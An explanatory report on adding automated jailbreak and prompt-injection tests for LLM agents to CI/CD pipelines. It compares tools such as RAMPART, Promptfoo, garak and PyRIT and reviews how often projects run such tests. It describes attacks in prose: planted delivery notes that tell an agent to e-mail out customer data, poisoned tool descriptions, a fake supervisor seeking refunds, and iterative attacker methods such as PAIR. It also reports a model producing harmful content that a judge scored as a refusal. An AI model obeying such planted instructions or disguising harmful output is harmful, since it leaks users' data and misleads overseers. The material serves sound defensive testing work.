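# Red teaming LLM agents in CI/CD pipelines: automated jailbreak tests and the risks of third-party tools and plug-ins

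## Agents, pipelines and third-party tools: the basic terms

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of program behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, means writing inputs meant to make the model break its rules and recording what happens. People can do this by hand. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an automated form in which one model writes attacks against a target model, and a judge (a program or a further model) checks whether each attack worked.

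Companies that build software agents on language models have begun to run such attacks inside their CI/CD pipelines. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is the series of automated steps that build, test and release software whenever its code changes. These tests matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent that breaks its rules may send money or delete files instead of just producing bad text, and it often does so through tools that another company wrote.

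### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name.

An online shop might have a customer-support agent with a refund tool written by the shop's own programmers, an e-mail tool, and an order-tracking tool from an outside delivery-data company. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The shop's application follows the sequence in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. It first sends the model the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names the tracking tool and gives the order number. The application runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came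 before. The model then either answers the customer or calls another tool, perhaps the refund tool, and the cycle repeats until it makes no more calls.

The model only produces text, and the application around it determines whether any action follows. A shop can therefore set limits in the application that users cannot change by persuading the model. The main example in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is a support worker who can grant refunds. OpenAI advises assuming that customers will sometimes mislead the agent and using ordinary code to limit how much any one customer can receive. A test that checks only the model's output may therefore record a failure even when the application would have blocked the action.

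Nobody can list an agent's tool calls in advance, because they depend on the task and on the data it encounters along the way. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, contrast this with conventional software, where a reviewer can work out a program's possible paths by reading the code. They regard this flexibility as the feature that makes agents useful, since an agent that hits an error should try something else. It also means that testers have to run an agent to learn how it handles hostile input, because reading its code will not show them.

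### Text that arrives with a tool

A model uses a tool's written definition to determine what the tool is for. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, this definition contains a name, a plain-text description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Anthropic's interface puts these definitions into a system prompt, ahead of the developer's own instructions. OpenAI also inserts them into the system message. A tool's description is therefore in the same part of the model's context (all the text available to it when it produces its next output) as the developer's rules.

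Developers write these descriptions to steer the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each, covering when the model should and should not use the tool. It is therefore hard to tell a hostile description from a helpful one by form alone. For example, an instruction to consult the tracking tool before every refund could be sound advice or the start of an attack.

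Results come back as text too, usually a string in whatever format the developer chooses, which the model then interprets. NIST attributes the resulting weakness to generative models combining the data and instruction channels. Developers train models to give some sources of text more authority than others, but NIST judged in 2025 that existing mitigations did not protect against every technique.

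A third-party tool supplies both code to run and text that the agent may obey. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, by Microsoft's red team, treats this as a new kind of supply-chain problem. It notes that a traditional supply-chain attack delivers malicious code, whereas a compromised agent component can change an agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions without altering any binary. It recommends treating tool descriptions as code.

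### MCP servers, skills and plug-ins

Third-party tools for agents are packaged in several ways. One is the MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the protocol as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The shop gets its order tracking through an MCP server. Errico and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the application that people use is the host, and a client inside it exchanges messages with the server. The client can start the server as a process on its own machine or connect to it over the web. A local server puts the supplier's code on the shop's computer. If the server is remote, the code stays with the supplier, and the shop sends out data and gets text back.

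Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client requests a list of tools from the server and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. The list may change over time. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the client has to tell them apart. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are optional claims about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Several other protections are only recommended, so a client can conform without them. These include checking results before they reach the model and making sure a person can refuse a tool call. SecurityWeek reports that the new version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

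A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. According to the Agent Skills documentation, the agent sees only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts where needed. Because every skill contains instructions the agent is supposed to follow, a reviewer has to judge whether they are benign, not just whether they are present. A test whose tasks never match the skill's description leaves the full instructions untested, because the agent never reads them.

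A plug-in is an installable package that adds tools, skills or other extensions to an agent. Anthropic defines a plug-in for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit). An enabled plug-in is part of every session. The names and descriptions of its skills take up space in the model's context on each turn, even if nobody uses them, and everything the plug-in runs has the user's privileges.

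### Jailbreaks, injections and compromised servers

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In the shop, a customer whose parcel arrived safely might claim to be a supervisor running a training exercise in which the refund rules do not apply. If the agent then calls the refund tool, the jailbreak has worked. NIST defines jailbreaks in terms of restrictions on a model's outputs. A tool call is an output, so the idea also applies to forbidden actions.

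In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool result. The user may be innocent. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the tracking record includes a delivery note from an outside seller. In the note, the seller has written an instruction for the agent to e-mail the customer's order history to an unfamiliar address. If the agent complies, the victim is its own user. NIST notes that this is often the case with these attacks.

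The planted text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI reproduces an e-mail from 2025, reported by outside researchers, that reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring but was written to get ChatGPT to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the trials that used one particular user request. The same attack on the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, which complicates tests meant to return a plain pass or fail.

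Whether an attack counts as a jailbreak or an injection depends on who the agent's user is. Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket in which a customer asks the agent to gather the company's logs and upload them to an outside address, supposedly for debugging. If the customer is typing directly to the agent, the customer is the user and the request is an attempted jailbreak. If an employee has told the agent to work through a queue of tickets, the employee is the user and the same request is an injection.

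The field uses these terms loosely. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST adds another category, direct prompt injection, for user instructions that compete with the developer's, and OpenAI's refund illustration treats the customer as a third party to the relationship between the agent and its employer. Readers of test results are better off checking who the supposed attacker was than relying on the label.

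The tracking server could also be compromised, either by the delivery-data company itself or by somebody who has broken into its systems. The attacker could rewrite the tool's description to instruct the agent to include the customer's e-mail address and payment details in every lookup. Security writers call this tool poisoning, and if it happens after the shop has reviewed and accepted the server, it is also a change after approval. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the description alone and have the server's code copy whatever order data it receives. The agent then behaves exactly as it should, so no number of attacks on the model would expose the theft.

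In the delivery note example, by contrast, a legitimate server passed on a stranger's words. Errico and colleagues make the same distinction between attackers. Content-injection attackers can only write into data that the agent will read, while supply-chain attackers control the server and can also run code.

The shop's agent also has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", a term Errico and colleagues take from Willison: access to private data (the order records), exposure to untrusted content (the delivery notes) and a way to send information out (the e-mail tool). Removing the e-mail tool would block the attack in the delivery note, but it would not help against a hostile tracking server, because every lookup already sends data to an outside company.

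### From a proposed change to a release

Suppose a programmer at the shop rewrites part of the agent's system prompt and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the repository, where the shared code is stored. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, opening a pull request can trigger a workflow, a set of jobs defined in a file stored with the code. Each job runs on a runner, a temporary machine that often holds credentials for other systems. GitHub provides a fresh virtual machine for each run, although organisations can host their own runners.

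The jobs build and test the software. If the results are good enough, somebody merges the change. Later stages then package the new version and deploy it, which means installing and configuring it on the machines that serve real customers. NIST lists the stages of a pipeline in this order.

A gate is a pipeline rule that stops a change or release when a test result falls short of a set threshold. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository owner can build one by marking certain checks as required, which prevents collaborators from merging until those checks pass. A "skipped" or "neutral" status also satisfies the requirement, so a required check does not by itself prove that any attack ran.

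Automated red teaming fits most naturally into the test stage, where the attacks run against the agent as it would be after the proposed change. An edited prompt, a newer model or an additional tool can alter how the agent responds, and these changes normally pass through the repository. A change that the delivery-data company makes on its own server creates no pull request at the shop, so it triggers no test there. GitHub can also run workflows on a schedule, which gives the shop a chance to notice such a change some time after it happens.

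### Three situations that share a vocabulary

Reports about agents, injections and pipelines can describe different arrangements. The shop's support agent, for example, is a product being tested in its maker's pipeline. The attacks on it are simulated, and the testers can use invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money.

Other agents work inside the pipeline, where they do jobs such as reviewing pull requests or sorting new issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file against a project. GitHub workflows can start when someone opens an issue, and on a public project that person may be a stranger. Course slides from UT Austin list pull requests and dependencies among the untrusted sources that can steer a coding agent. They list the command line, the network and cloud services among the places where the agent can do damage. Attacks on these agents are a real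 threat, and would probably target the company's source code or the credentials on the runner.

A third-party component, whether an MCP server, a skill or a plug-in, can be part of either arrangement. For example, a pull request might add a plug-in to the support agent, and the agent that reviews the request might have plug-ins of its own. If the support agent resists jailbreak tests, that is very little evidence that the reviewer would too, because the reviewer has different instructions and tools and faces different attackers.

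Microsoft's red team found that testing the underlying model alone does not reveal some failures in the systems built on it. One example is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later steps, although no single step triggers a safety control. The team found that testers have to run complete tasks through the whole system to find such failures.

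## How adversarial tests are put into a pipeline, and how many projects do it

An adversarial test of a whole agent needs more components than an ordinary software test because it has to supply the hostile input, simulate the customer, monitor what the agent does and decide whether it misbehaved. Several tools now do parts of this work, and their documentation describes how a team can turn an attack into a check that blocks a release. The documentation does not show how many attacks such a check would catch or how many teams build one, though a survey of public code provides some evidence on the second question.

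### One test from start to finish

The shop could use RAMPART to test whether its agent follows the delivery note's instruction to e-mail out a customer's order history. RAMPART is an open-source framework from Microsoft's red team for checking agents during development. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that RAMPART tests are standard tests for pytest, a widely used program for testing Python code. The shop's programmers can therefore keep the attacks beside their other tests and run them all with the same command.

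When a programmer opens a pull request that edits the system prompt, GitHub starts a runner, which installs the edited agent in a test environment with invented customers and harmless copies of its tools. The runner then starts pytest.

RAMPART has no built-in connection to the shop's agent, so the programmers write an adapter, a short piece of code that passes messages to the agent and reports its actions. According to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, the adapter should report the text of each reply, each tool call with its arguments, and any side effects it can observe, such as a web request.

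The rest of the test follows the order in Microsoft's *XPIA* (cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for an indirect injection). The test writes the hostile note into an invented parcel's tracking record and waits until the agent's systems can find it. It then sends the agent a harmless question from an invented customer about where the parcel is. The agent looks up the record and reads the note. After each reply, an evaluator, the judge in this test, checks whether the agent has called the e-mail tool with any address other than the customer's. The conversation stops when the evaluator finds such a call or, by default, after five exchanges. Finally, the test restores the original record, even after a crash, so that the note cannot affect the next test.

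A programmer can supply the attack text, perhaps copied from a real incident, or a language model can write variants. RAMPART can also have a model play the customer and adjust its questions to the agent's answers.

If the adapter reported only the agent's text, the evaluator would have no record of an e-mail call and could not detect this attack. RAMPART partly guards against this by changing the verdict from "safe" to "undetermined" when an adapter declares that it can observe only text and no tool calls appear. This works only if the declaration is correct. If the adapter declares that it reports tool calls but a bug drops them, the agent could e-mail the order history on every run and still get a "safe" verdict. The shop can catch this with what Microsoft's *Overview* calls a probe, a test that passes when the agent does something it should. If a customer asks for a receipt by e-mail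 and the adapter reports no call to the e-mail tool, either the agent or the adapter is broken.

An attack may work on only some runs, so the test should run more than once. The example in Microsoft's *CI Integration* repeats a test ten times with a threshold of 80%. In its announcement, Microsoft says that with such a threshold an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs", which suggests that two successful attacks in ten would be acceptable. The code in Microsoft's *API Reference* is stricter. A single unsafe run fails the whole group, and the 80% threshold only allows for runs that crashed or ended without a clear verdict.

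When pytest finishes, it returns an exit code of zero if every test passed, and pipelines normally treat any other code as a failure. Pytest returns 1 if some tests failed and 5 if it found no tests, so a run that has accidentally lost all its attack tests also stops the build. If the shop requires this check, nobody can merge the new system prompt until it passes. RAMPART doesn't change pytest's exit codes, and it runs each repetition as a separate pytest test. One crashed repetition might therefore fail the build even though the group has met its 80% threshold, and a team would do well to test this before relying on the threshold.

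Because the runner is temporary, the pipeline also has to save the results elsewhere. RAMPART can write the totals and the result of each run to a structured file that a dashboard can read. The sample summary in Microsoft's *pytest Integration* groups results by type of harm, such as data exfiltration or memory poisoning. It also gives an attack success rate, which is the share of runs, excluding errors, in which the attack reached its goal. The file should later show whether a certain release passed the delivery-note test.

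### What each tool automates

The shop's programmers still had to write most of that test. RAMPART also has only one ready-made attack type so far, indirect injection, so testing the case of the customer who pretends to be a supervisor would take more work. Other tools need less code from the team, but they differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they can observe.

Promptfoo is an open-source command-line tool that works from a configuration file. According to Promptfoo, the file's most important parts are the target, the plugins, the strategies and the purpose. Plugins here generate hostile inputs and are unrelated to the plug-ins that extend an agent. Strategies are ways of delivering those inputs, such as wrapping them in a known jailbreak. The purpose describes the system and guides the generation of attacks. The shop might write that its agent answers questions about orders and may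 refund only parcels that never arrived. Promptfoo would then generate and run attacks on that rule. The target can be a model or the address of a complete application. If the shop chose the bare model, the run would not test the refund tool or the code that limits refunds.

NVIDIA maintains garak, which is closer to a conventional vulnerability scanner. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 probes (sets of attacks), each paired with detectors that check the responses for a particular failure. By default, garak sends each prompt five times and reports how many responses were acceptable. A team can therefore try many known attacks without writing its own, and it can test a whole agent by pointing garak at the agent's web address. One group of probes targets agents specifically. Garak writes a full report and a separate log of successful attacks, but NVIDIA describes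 no gate, so the team would have to write the step that reads the report and stops the build.

RAMPART is built on PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), a Microsoft library. Microsoft intends PyRIT for security researchers looking for weaknesses in a finished system, and RAMPART for engineers still building one. PyRIT can hold a long conversation with its target, using one model to rewrite the attack after each refusal and another to score the replies.

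*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with the OWASP AI Exchange, an AI security project, examines how well this works for agents. The main limitation it identifies is that PyRIT judges text. PyRIT cannot observe which tools the agent calls, does not track the agent's internal state and tests only one target at a time. In the shop, a fake supervisor might get the agent to call the refund tool and then reply that it cannot discuss refunds, which PyRIT would record as a refusal. PyRIT could also make the opposite mistake, because a model can announce a refund it never made.

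The same limitation affects tests whose names suggest they do more. The Alliance's example of a memory-poisoning test sends messages claiming that the agent was given some permission earlier. This shows whether the model accepts a false claim about its past, but adds nothing to the agent's stored memory. The Alliance ran its tests on GPT-4, which is now an old model, but that matters little for a finding about what the tool can observe. Its percentage scores are less useful. For example, it rates PyRIT at 40% for validating whole agents without explaining how it arrived at the number. It also found that PyRIT scripts run easily enough in pipelines, but that teams have to build the integration themselves.

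Microsoft has also built a commercial service on PyRIT, the AI Red Teaming Agent in its Foundry platform, which does cover tool calls. According to Microsoft (2025), the service drafts a list of prohibited and high-risk actions, which a person must confirm or edit, and then generates attacks from the agent's tool settings and descriptions. It tests indirect injections by planting the attack in the output of a mock tool, a stand-in that returns prepared data. Teams can start these runs from a pipeline. Generating attacks from tool descriptions saves a lot of work for teams with dozens of tools. But if a description omits something the tool can do, the service is unlikely to test for it, and an outside supplier may have written that description.

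Microsoft offers the service as a preview and does not recommend it for production workloads. The mock tools can return synthetic data but cannot imitate a tool's behaviour, so the service could not reproduce, for example, a refund tool that rejects a second refund for the same order. Because the service uses a language model to judge which attacks succeeded, Microsoft also warns of false positives and advises people to review the results before acting on them.

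| Tool | The team supplies | The tool supplies | Evidence it judges | Route to a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Configuration file with target and purpose | Generated attacks, scoring, reports | Whatever the target returns | Exit code or a short script |
| RAMPART | Adapter, scenarios, forbidden actions | Injection procedure, repeated runs, evaluators, reports | Text, tool calls and side effects, if the adapter reports them | Pytest's exit code |
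| PyRIT | Attack data, connection, choice of scoring | Multi-turn attacks, scoring, logs | Text replies | Script written by the team |
| Foundry AI Red Teaming Agent | A Foundry agent and a confirmed list of prohibited actions | Attacks based on tool descriptions, mock tools, scoring | Replies and tool calls | Pipeline step written by the team |
| garak | Connection to the target | More than 190 probes with detectors | Responses | Script written by the team |

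### What Promptfoo's sample configurations let through

Teams often start from a sample pipeline and change only what they must, so the sample's defaults matter. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* offers several samples. They run evaluations, which check the quality of the agent's answers, on pull requests, and run red-team scans once a day.

Promptfoo's sample GitHub workflow for evaluations runs only if a pull request changes Promptfoo's configuration file or something in the prompts folder. This saves money and time by skipping unrelated changes, such as a new shop logo. However, it also skips changes elsewhere in the repository that can make the agent less safe, such as an edit to the refund tool's code or description, or the connection of a new MCP server. Users are meant to adjust the list of folders, and the shop could add its tool definitions, its server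 list and the setting that selects the model.

A list of folders cannot cover changes made outside the repository, such as those on the delivery-data company's server. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version from the provider or an update to the documents a system searches can also change how the system behaves. A daily scan can detect a change to the tracking server only if the agent under test is connected to the real one. The copy of the tracking tool that keeps the shop's tests harmless would keep returning the old descriptions and results. The shop could use the copy for most attacks and add a daily check that fetches the real server's tool descriptions and compares them with the approved ones.

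With a daily scan, a team that releases several times a day could put a vulnerable system prompt in front of customers in the morning and not find out until after midnight. Promptfoo's sample scan also has no step that checks the results against a limit. The scan isn't tied to a pull request, so even a failed scan would not block one, and somebody has to read the report and act on it.

The evaluation samples do have gates. One stops the build if any test fails, and the other stops it if the pass rate is below 95%. The second rule is sensible for answer quality, because a few awkward answers should not hold up a release. If the shop applied it to 400 attacks, however, the build would pass even if 20 succeeded, and an attacker who found one of those working messages could send it again. The pass rate also gives every attack equal weight, whether it produces a rude reply or an unauthorised refund.

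Both gates also ignore errors. The 95% calculation divides the passes by the passes plus the failures, and a crashed test counts as neither. If 200 of the 400 attacks crashed and ten of the others succeeded, the pass rate would again be 95%. If all 400 crashed, the stricter gate would find no failures and report that all the tests had passed.

The command that runs the tests may stop the build before either gate is reached. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, it returns exit code 100 if any test fails or if the pass rate is below a threshold the team has set, and 1 for any other error. In a pipeline that halts at the first non-zero code, a failed test would therefore stop the script with the 95% rule before it reaches its calculation. Teams can override the exit code for failed tests, which would let the looser rule take effect. Anyone who copies the sample should check how the pipeline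 responds by deliberately making one test fail and another crash.

RAMPART counts a crashed run against the group's pass rate but leaves it out of the attack success rate. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also leaves errored attacks out of the success rate. However, its *Scoring attacks* warns that the result's "passed" field is always true for an errored attack, and directs users to a different field. A gate that read "passed" would count every errored attack as a successful defence.

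Promptfoo also caches the model's replies and reuses them when a request repeats. Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* recommends this to save time and money. Caching is on by default, and stored replies last 14 days according to a 2025 version of its documentation, though one of the pipeline samples sets 24 hours. With caching on, a test may report how the agent used to behave. Suppose the tests send customers' messages to the agent's web address. If the tracking server has changed since yesterday but the message is the same, the cache could supply yesterday's safe reply. Caching also defeats the purpose of repeated runs, since ten copies of one stored reply don't show how much the agent varies. It suits evaluations of unchanged prompts much better than attacks, so the shop should probably turn it off for attacks.

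The samples download the latest version of Promptfoo on each run. The shop gets new attacks automatically, but a sudden rise in successful attacks might come from a new version of the test tool rather than a change in the agent. RAMPART instead pins PyRIT to one exact version, according to Microsoft's *Release Process*. Pinning also matters for security, because the test tool is a dependency that an attacker could compromise, and it runs in an environment that holds the shop's model credentials.

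Promptfoo's reports can include the pipeline run and the exact version of the code, which makes it easier to trace a failure to a change. Its GitHub action can also test the prompts before and after an edit and post the comparison on the pull request. Reports of successful attacks need careful handling because they list messages that work against the agent until the shop fixes it. Several of the samples turn on a sharing option that creates a link to the results, but Promptfoo also has settings that remove test inputs and replies from its output.

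### Searching for attacks and keeping the ones that work

A search for new attacks should be broad and varied, which makes it slow and its results unpredictable. But tests that guard against old attacks and can block a pull request should fail only because of the change being tested. If the attacks differ on each run, a programmer who corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt may find the pull request blocked by a weakness that had been there for months.

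Teams can separate the search for new attacks from regression testing. They search by hand or on a schedule, check which apparent successes are real, and fix the agent. They then save each real attack as a regression test that runs on every relevant change. Promptfoo has one command that generates and runs new attacks, and another that runs a saved file of attacks. A team could use the first at night and the second on pull requests.

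Searching for jailbreaks is becoming faster. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports on an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that took one person's plain-language goals and carried out 674 attacks in about three hours. The target was Llama Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in April 2025, so the speed is more informative than the number of successes. A comprehensive assessment would take days. Some models also refused to act as the attacker because they judged the work harmful, and the firm used a single model, Kimi 2.5, as both attacker and judge. Someone must then check which of several hundred findings are real weaknesses and which are the judge's mistakes, because a false finding that becomes a regression test could block changes for no reason.

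Microsoft built RAMPART largely for the second half of the routine. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, says the company's incident responders used it before its release to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability. They tested how well each variant worked, applied fixes and ran the variants again. Kumar says this turned weeks of expert work into hours, but gives no further measurements. Variants are useful however much time they save, because if the shop tested only the original delivery note, a filter that looked for its exact words would pass, and the seller could get around it by rephrasing the note.

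Promptfoo has an automatic version of the same idea. Its *Retry Strategy* page describes how a new scan looks up attacks that previously succeeded against the same target and adds them to the new ones. This is weaker than a saved test file for three reasons. In Promptfoo's example, the tool combines five new attacks with the old ones, removes duplicates and keeps the five it ranks as most relevant, so an old attack can be dropped. The tool also identifies the target by its label, so a team that renames its agent would lose the link to earlier results. Most importantly for a pipeline, the 2025 version of the feature used only a local database. A temporary runner starts without that database, so the tool has no earlier attacks to retry unless the team saves and restores it each time. Storing the attacks in the repository with the code avoids these problems, and reviewers will see when somebody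 deletes one.

A passing regression test shows only that one known attack, in the forms somebody saved, did not work this time. Microsoft's claim that an issue encoded as a RAMPART test "is permanently covered" and never silently returns is therefore too strong. An agent that follows the planted note once in fifty runs will usually pass ten repetitions. A new model may also pass with the old wording and fail with a slightly different one. Before the fix goes in, the saved attack should be shown to succeed against the unfixed agent. Otherwise the test may pass later because the adapter is broken or the note never reached the agent.

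Microsoft suggests adding a safety test in the same pull request that connects a tool or data source to the agent. The shop, for example, could have included the delivery-note test in the pull request that first connected the tracking server. Reviewers would then have had to think about who can write to tracking records before the agent began reading them.

### How many projects run such tests

The best available count comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. The researchers selected these from 5,852 search results after removing duplicates and unsuitable projects. Each project needed at least 100 stars as of May 2026, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. It also had to connect to a language model, contain a program that people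 could run or install, and give the model at least one way to act, such as running commands or calling plug-ins. Reviewers examined each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They used automated searches and a language model to find candidate files, which people then checked.

Of the projects studied, 137 (87.3%) had conventional software tests, 95 (60.5%) had tests aimed at security or safety, and 78 (49.7%) had evaluations, benchmarks or something resembling red teaming. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

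Most of the tests counted in the third figure check whether an agent can do its job, with no attacker involved, so the figure does not show that half of these projects do red teaming. The category includes tests in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, that check whether the agent chooses the expected tools, and scripts that evaluate a research agent from Alibaba.

The number of projects that run actual attacks against a working agent may be even lower than eight. One of the eight, oh-my-claudecode, was counted because it tests that a fixed header comes first in the prompts for its sub-agents and that the software rejects suspicious file paths. These tests are useful because they give the same result every time, so they can block a merge without a dispute over thresholds, but they do not show whether a model would follow a hostile instruction. The study also does not count how many projects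 let the results of actual attacks block a merge.

Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of affected projects lacked prompt-injection or adversarial tests. This figure covers only some of the 157 projects, probably the 45 in which reviewers recorded a path from untrusted content to a sensitive action, since 44 out of 45 is 97.8%. If so, only one of the projects that most obviously needed an injection test had one.

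In 127 projects (80.9%), MCP servers, plug-ins or skills could extend the agent's abilities, and 119 of those projects had some form of approval or authorisation control. Adding controls before adversarial tests may be reasonable for a small team, because a control such as a refund limit holds even against wordings that no test has tried. However, the reviewers recorded only whether a control existed, not whether it worked, and they found that projects often protected one route to an action and left another less clearly protected. An adversarial test that runs a whole task is one way to find an unprotected route.

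The study's figures are approximate where they depend on judgement, because the researchers developed their categories while reading the projects and did not calculate how often two reviewers agreed. The adversarial category has so few projects that reclassifying two or three would noticeably change its percentage, though such tests would still be uncommon. The sample also leans towards coding and browser agents. Only 14 projects were built for a specific field, and a shop's support agent would be unusual among them.

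Companies' private practice may be different. OpenAI clearly sees a market for these tests, as it announced on 9 March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose tools it said were trusted by more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI (2026) said it would build automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, and continue to develop the open-source version of Promptfoo. It has since published a guide for customers moving from its own evaluation product to Promptfoo, which it says they can run on their own machines or in a pipeline. Microsoft says the software company Blue Yonder uses its Foundry service to look for risks before deployment.

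These are the companies' own statements about products they sell, and they omit most of the relevant details. Promptfoo tests the quality of answers as well as their safety, so a company might count towards the 25% if one team uses it to compare two prompts, even if nobody there has ever run an attack or set up a gate.

Public repositories, by contrast, can leave out tests that companies do run. Dai and colleagues note that repositories may not show hosted services, the model provider's controls or the settings of a particular deployment, and their study excludes closed-source agents. Developers also have good reason to keep adversarial tests private, because the tests may describe attacks that still work. A company could publish its agent's code but run adversarial tests every night from a private repository, and reviewers of the public code would find none of them.

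## Tests for jailbreak susceptibility

A jailbreak test needs a forbidden goal, a way of asking for it, a set configuration for the agent under test, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Researchers have worked mostly on the way of asking, but a result means little unless the other three are right.

### One test case

For the shop, the goal might be a refund on an order that the tracking record shows as delivered and signed for. The test should give the agent clear evidence, such as this record, that policy rules out the refund. If a customer lies about a missing parcel and the agent cannot check, the refund is a loss to fraud but not a jailbreak, because the policy allowed it on the facts the agent had.

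A test can make its request through a fixed message, such as one from a customer pretending to be a supervisor, or through a procedure that writes messages during the test. Every test set should also include a plain request without a trick, as a baseline for judging whether the trick made a difference.

The configuration includes the model and its settings, the system prompt, the tools, the invented customer records and any limits in the application. A result for one configuration may not hold for another. *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated audit of command-line agents, moved several models from one agent framework to another. The models refused nothing in either framework, but the audit's catastrophic-risk score for GLM-4.5 rose from 60.7 to 71.0.

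The test should count an attack as successful if the agent called the refund tool for that order, because the wording of the reply is a poor measure. In *ANCHOR*, an automated judge marked two runs of GPT-5.2 as refusals, but human readers found that the model had produced the complete harmful material both times, under labels such as "facility security".

Replies can also leave it unclear whether the assistant called a tool. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a deliberately vulnerable assistant with a document tool that only administrators may use. An ordinary user asked for a file of airline contract rates. The assistant said it was presenting the file's contents, but it listed general office procedures and no rates. The grader, a language model, counted the attack as successful because the assistant claimed to have fetched the file. The assistant's tools return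 invented data, so it may well have called the forbidden tool, but it could also have made up the text itself. A log of tool calls would have shown which happened.

The rule should ignore a call that only looks up whether an order qualifies for a refund, which is harmless, but flag a voucher for the same amount, because it gives the attacker what they wanted through a different tool. If the application blocks a forbidden refund, the test should record the attempt and the block separately.

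### Ways of asking, from cheap to expensive

**Stored templates.** A template is a fixed text with a gap for the harmful request, such as a role-play in which the rules do not apply. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried ten popular templates from a public website. On average, the templates worked for 20% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and none on two Claude models. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) sent stored prompts from eight earlier sources to newer models. On GPT-5.4, the prompts from five of the eight sources never succeeded, and the most successful set worked 1.4% of the time. Passing a test built from a public collection is therefore weak evidence that a current model resists jailbreaks. Attacks that once worked on the shop's own agent make a more informative test.

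**Transformations.** A program can also change the form of a request while keeping its meaning, for example by translating it, encoding it or replacing letters with similar-looking digits. This can work if safety training covers the request in one form but not in another. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) applied seven simple rewordings, such as swapping in synonyms or changing "I" to "a person", to 97 harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the originals. The researchers then sent 1,836 variants to both models. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model complied with a variant after refusing the original, but the researchers confirmed only 19, or about one in 190 messages. Some of these successes were repeatable. Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group, then listed slurs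 against another in five runs out of five. The shop could vary the customer's name, the product and the excuse in the same way.

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second model acts as the attacker. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker revises its message using the reply and the score. Each message reaches the target without the earlier attempts. PAIR normally runs 30 of these searches in parallel with up to three attempts in each, so it makes at most 90 calls to the target for one goal.

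This kind of attacker can learn from an agent's refusals. If the shop's agent explains that it gives refunds only for parcels that never arrived, the attacker can reply that the courier delivered an empty box.

PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4, with an average of 23.7 calls per success. If each failed search used all 90 allowed calls, the average over all requests was about 58, which is the better number for a budget.

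*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR by having the attacker write several variations, four by default, of each message kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the goal before they are sent to the target. It then scores the target's replies to the rest, and the ten highest-scoring messages go on to the next round. The search stops when a reply gets the top score, or after ten rounds.

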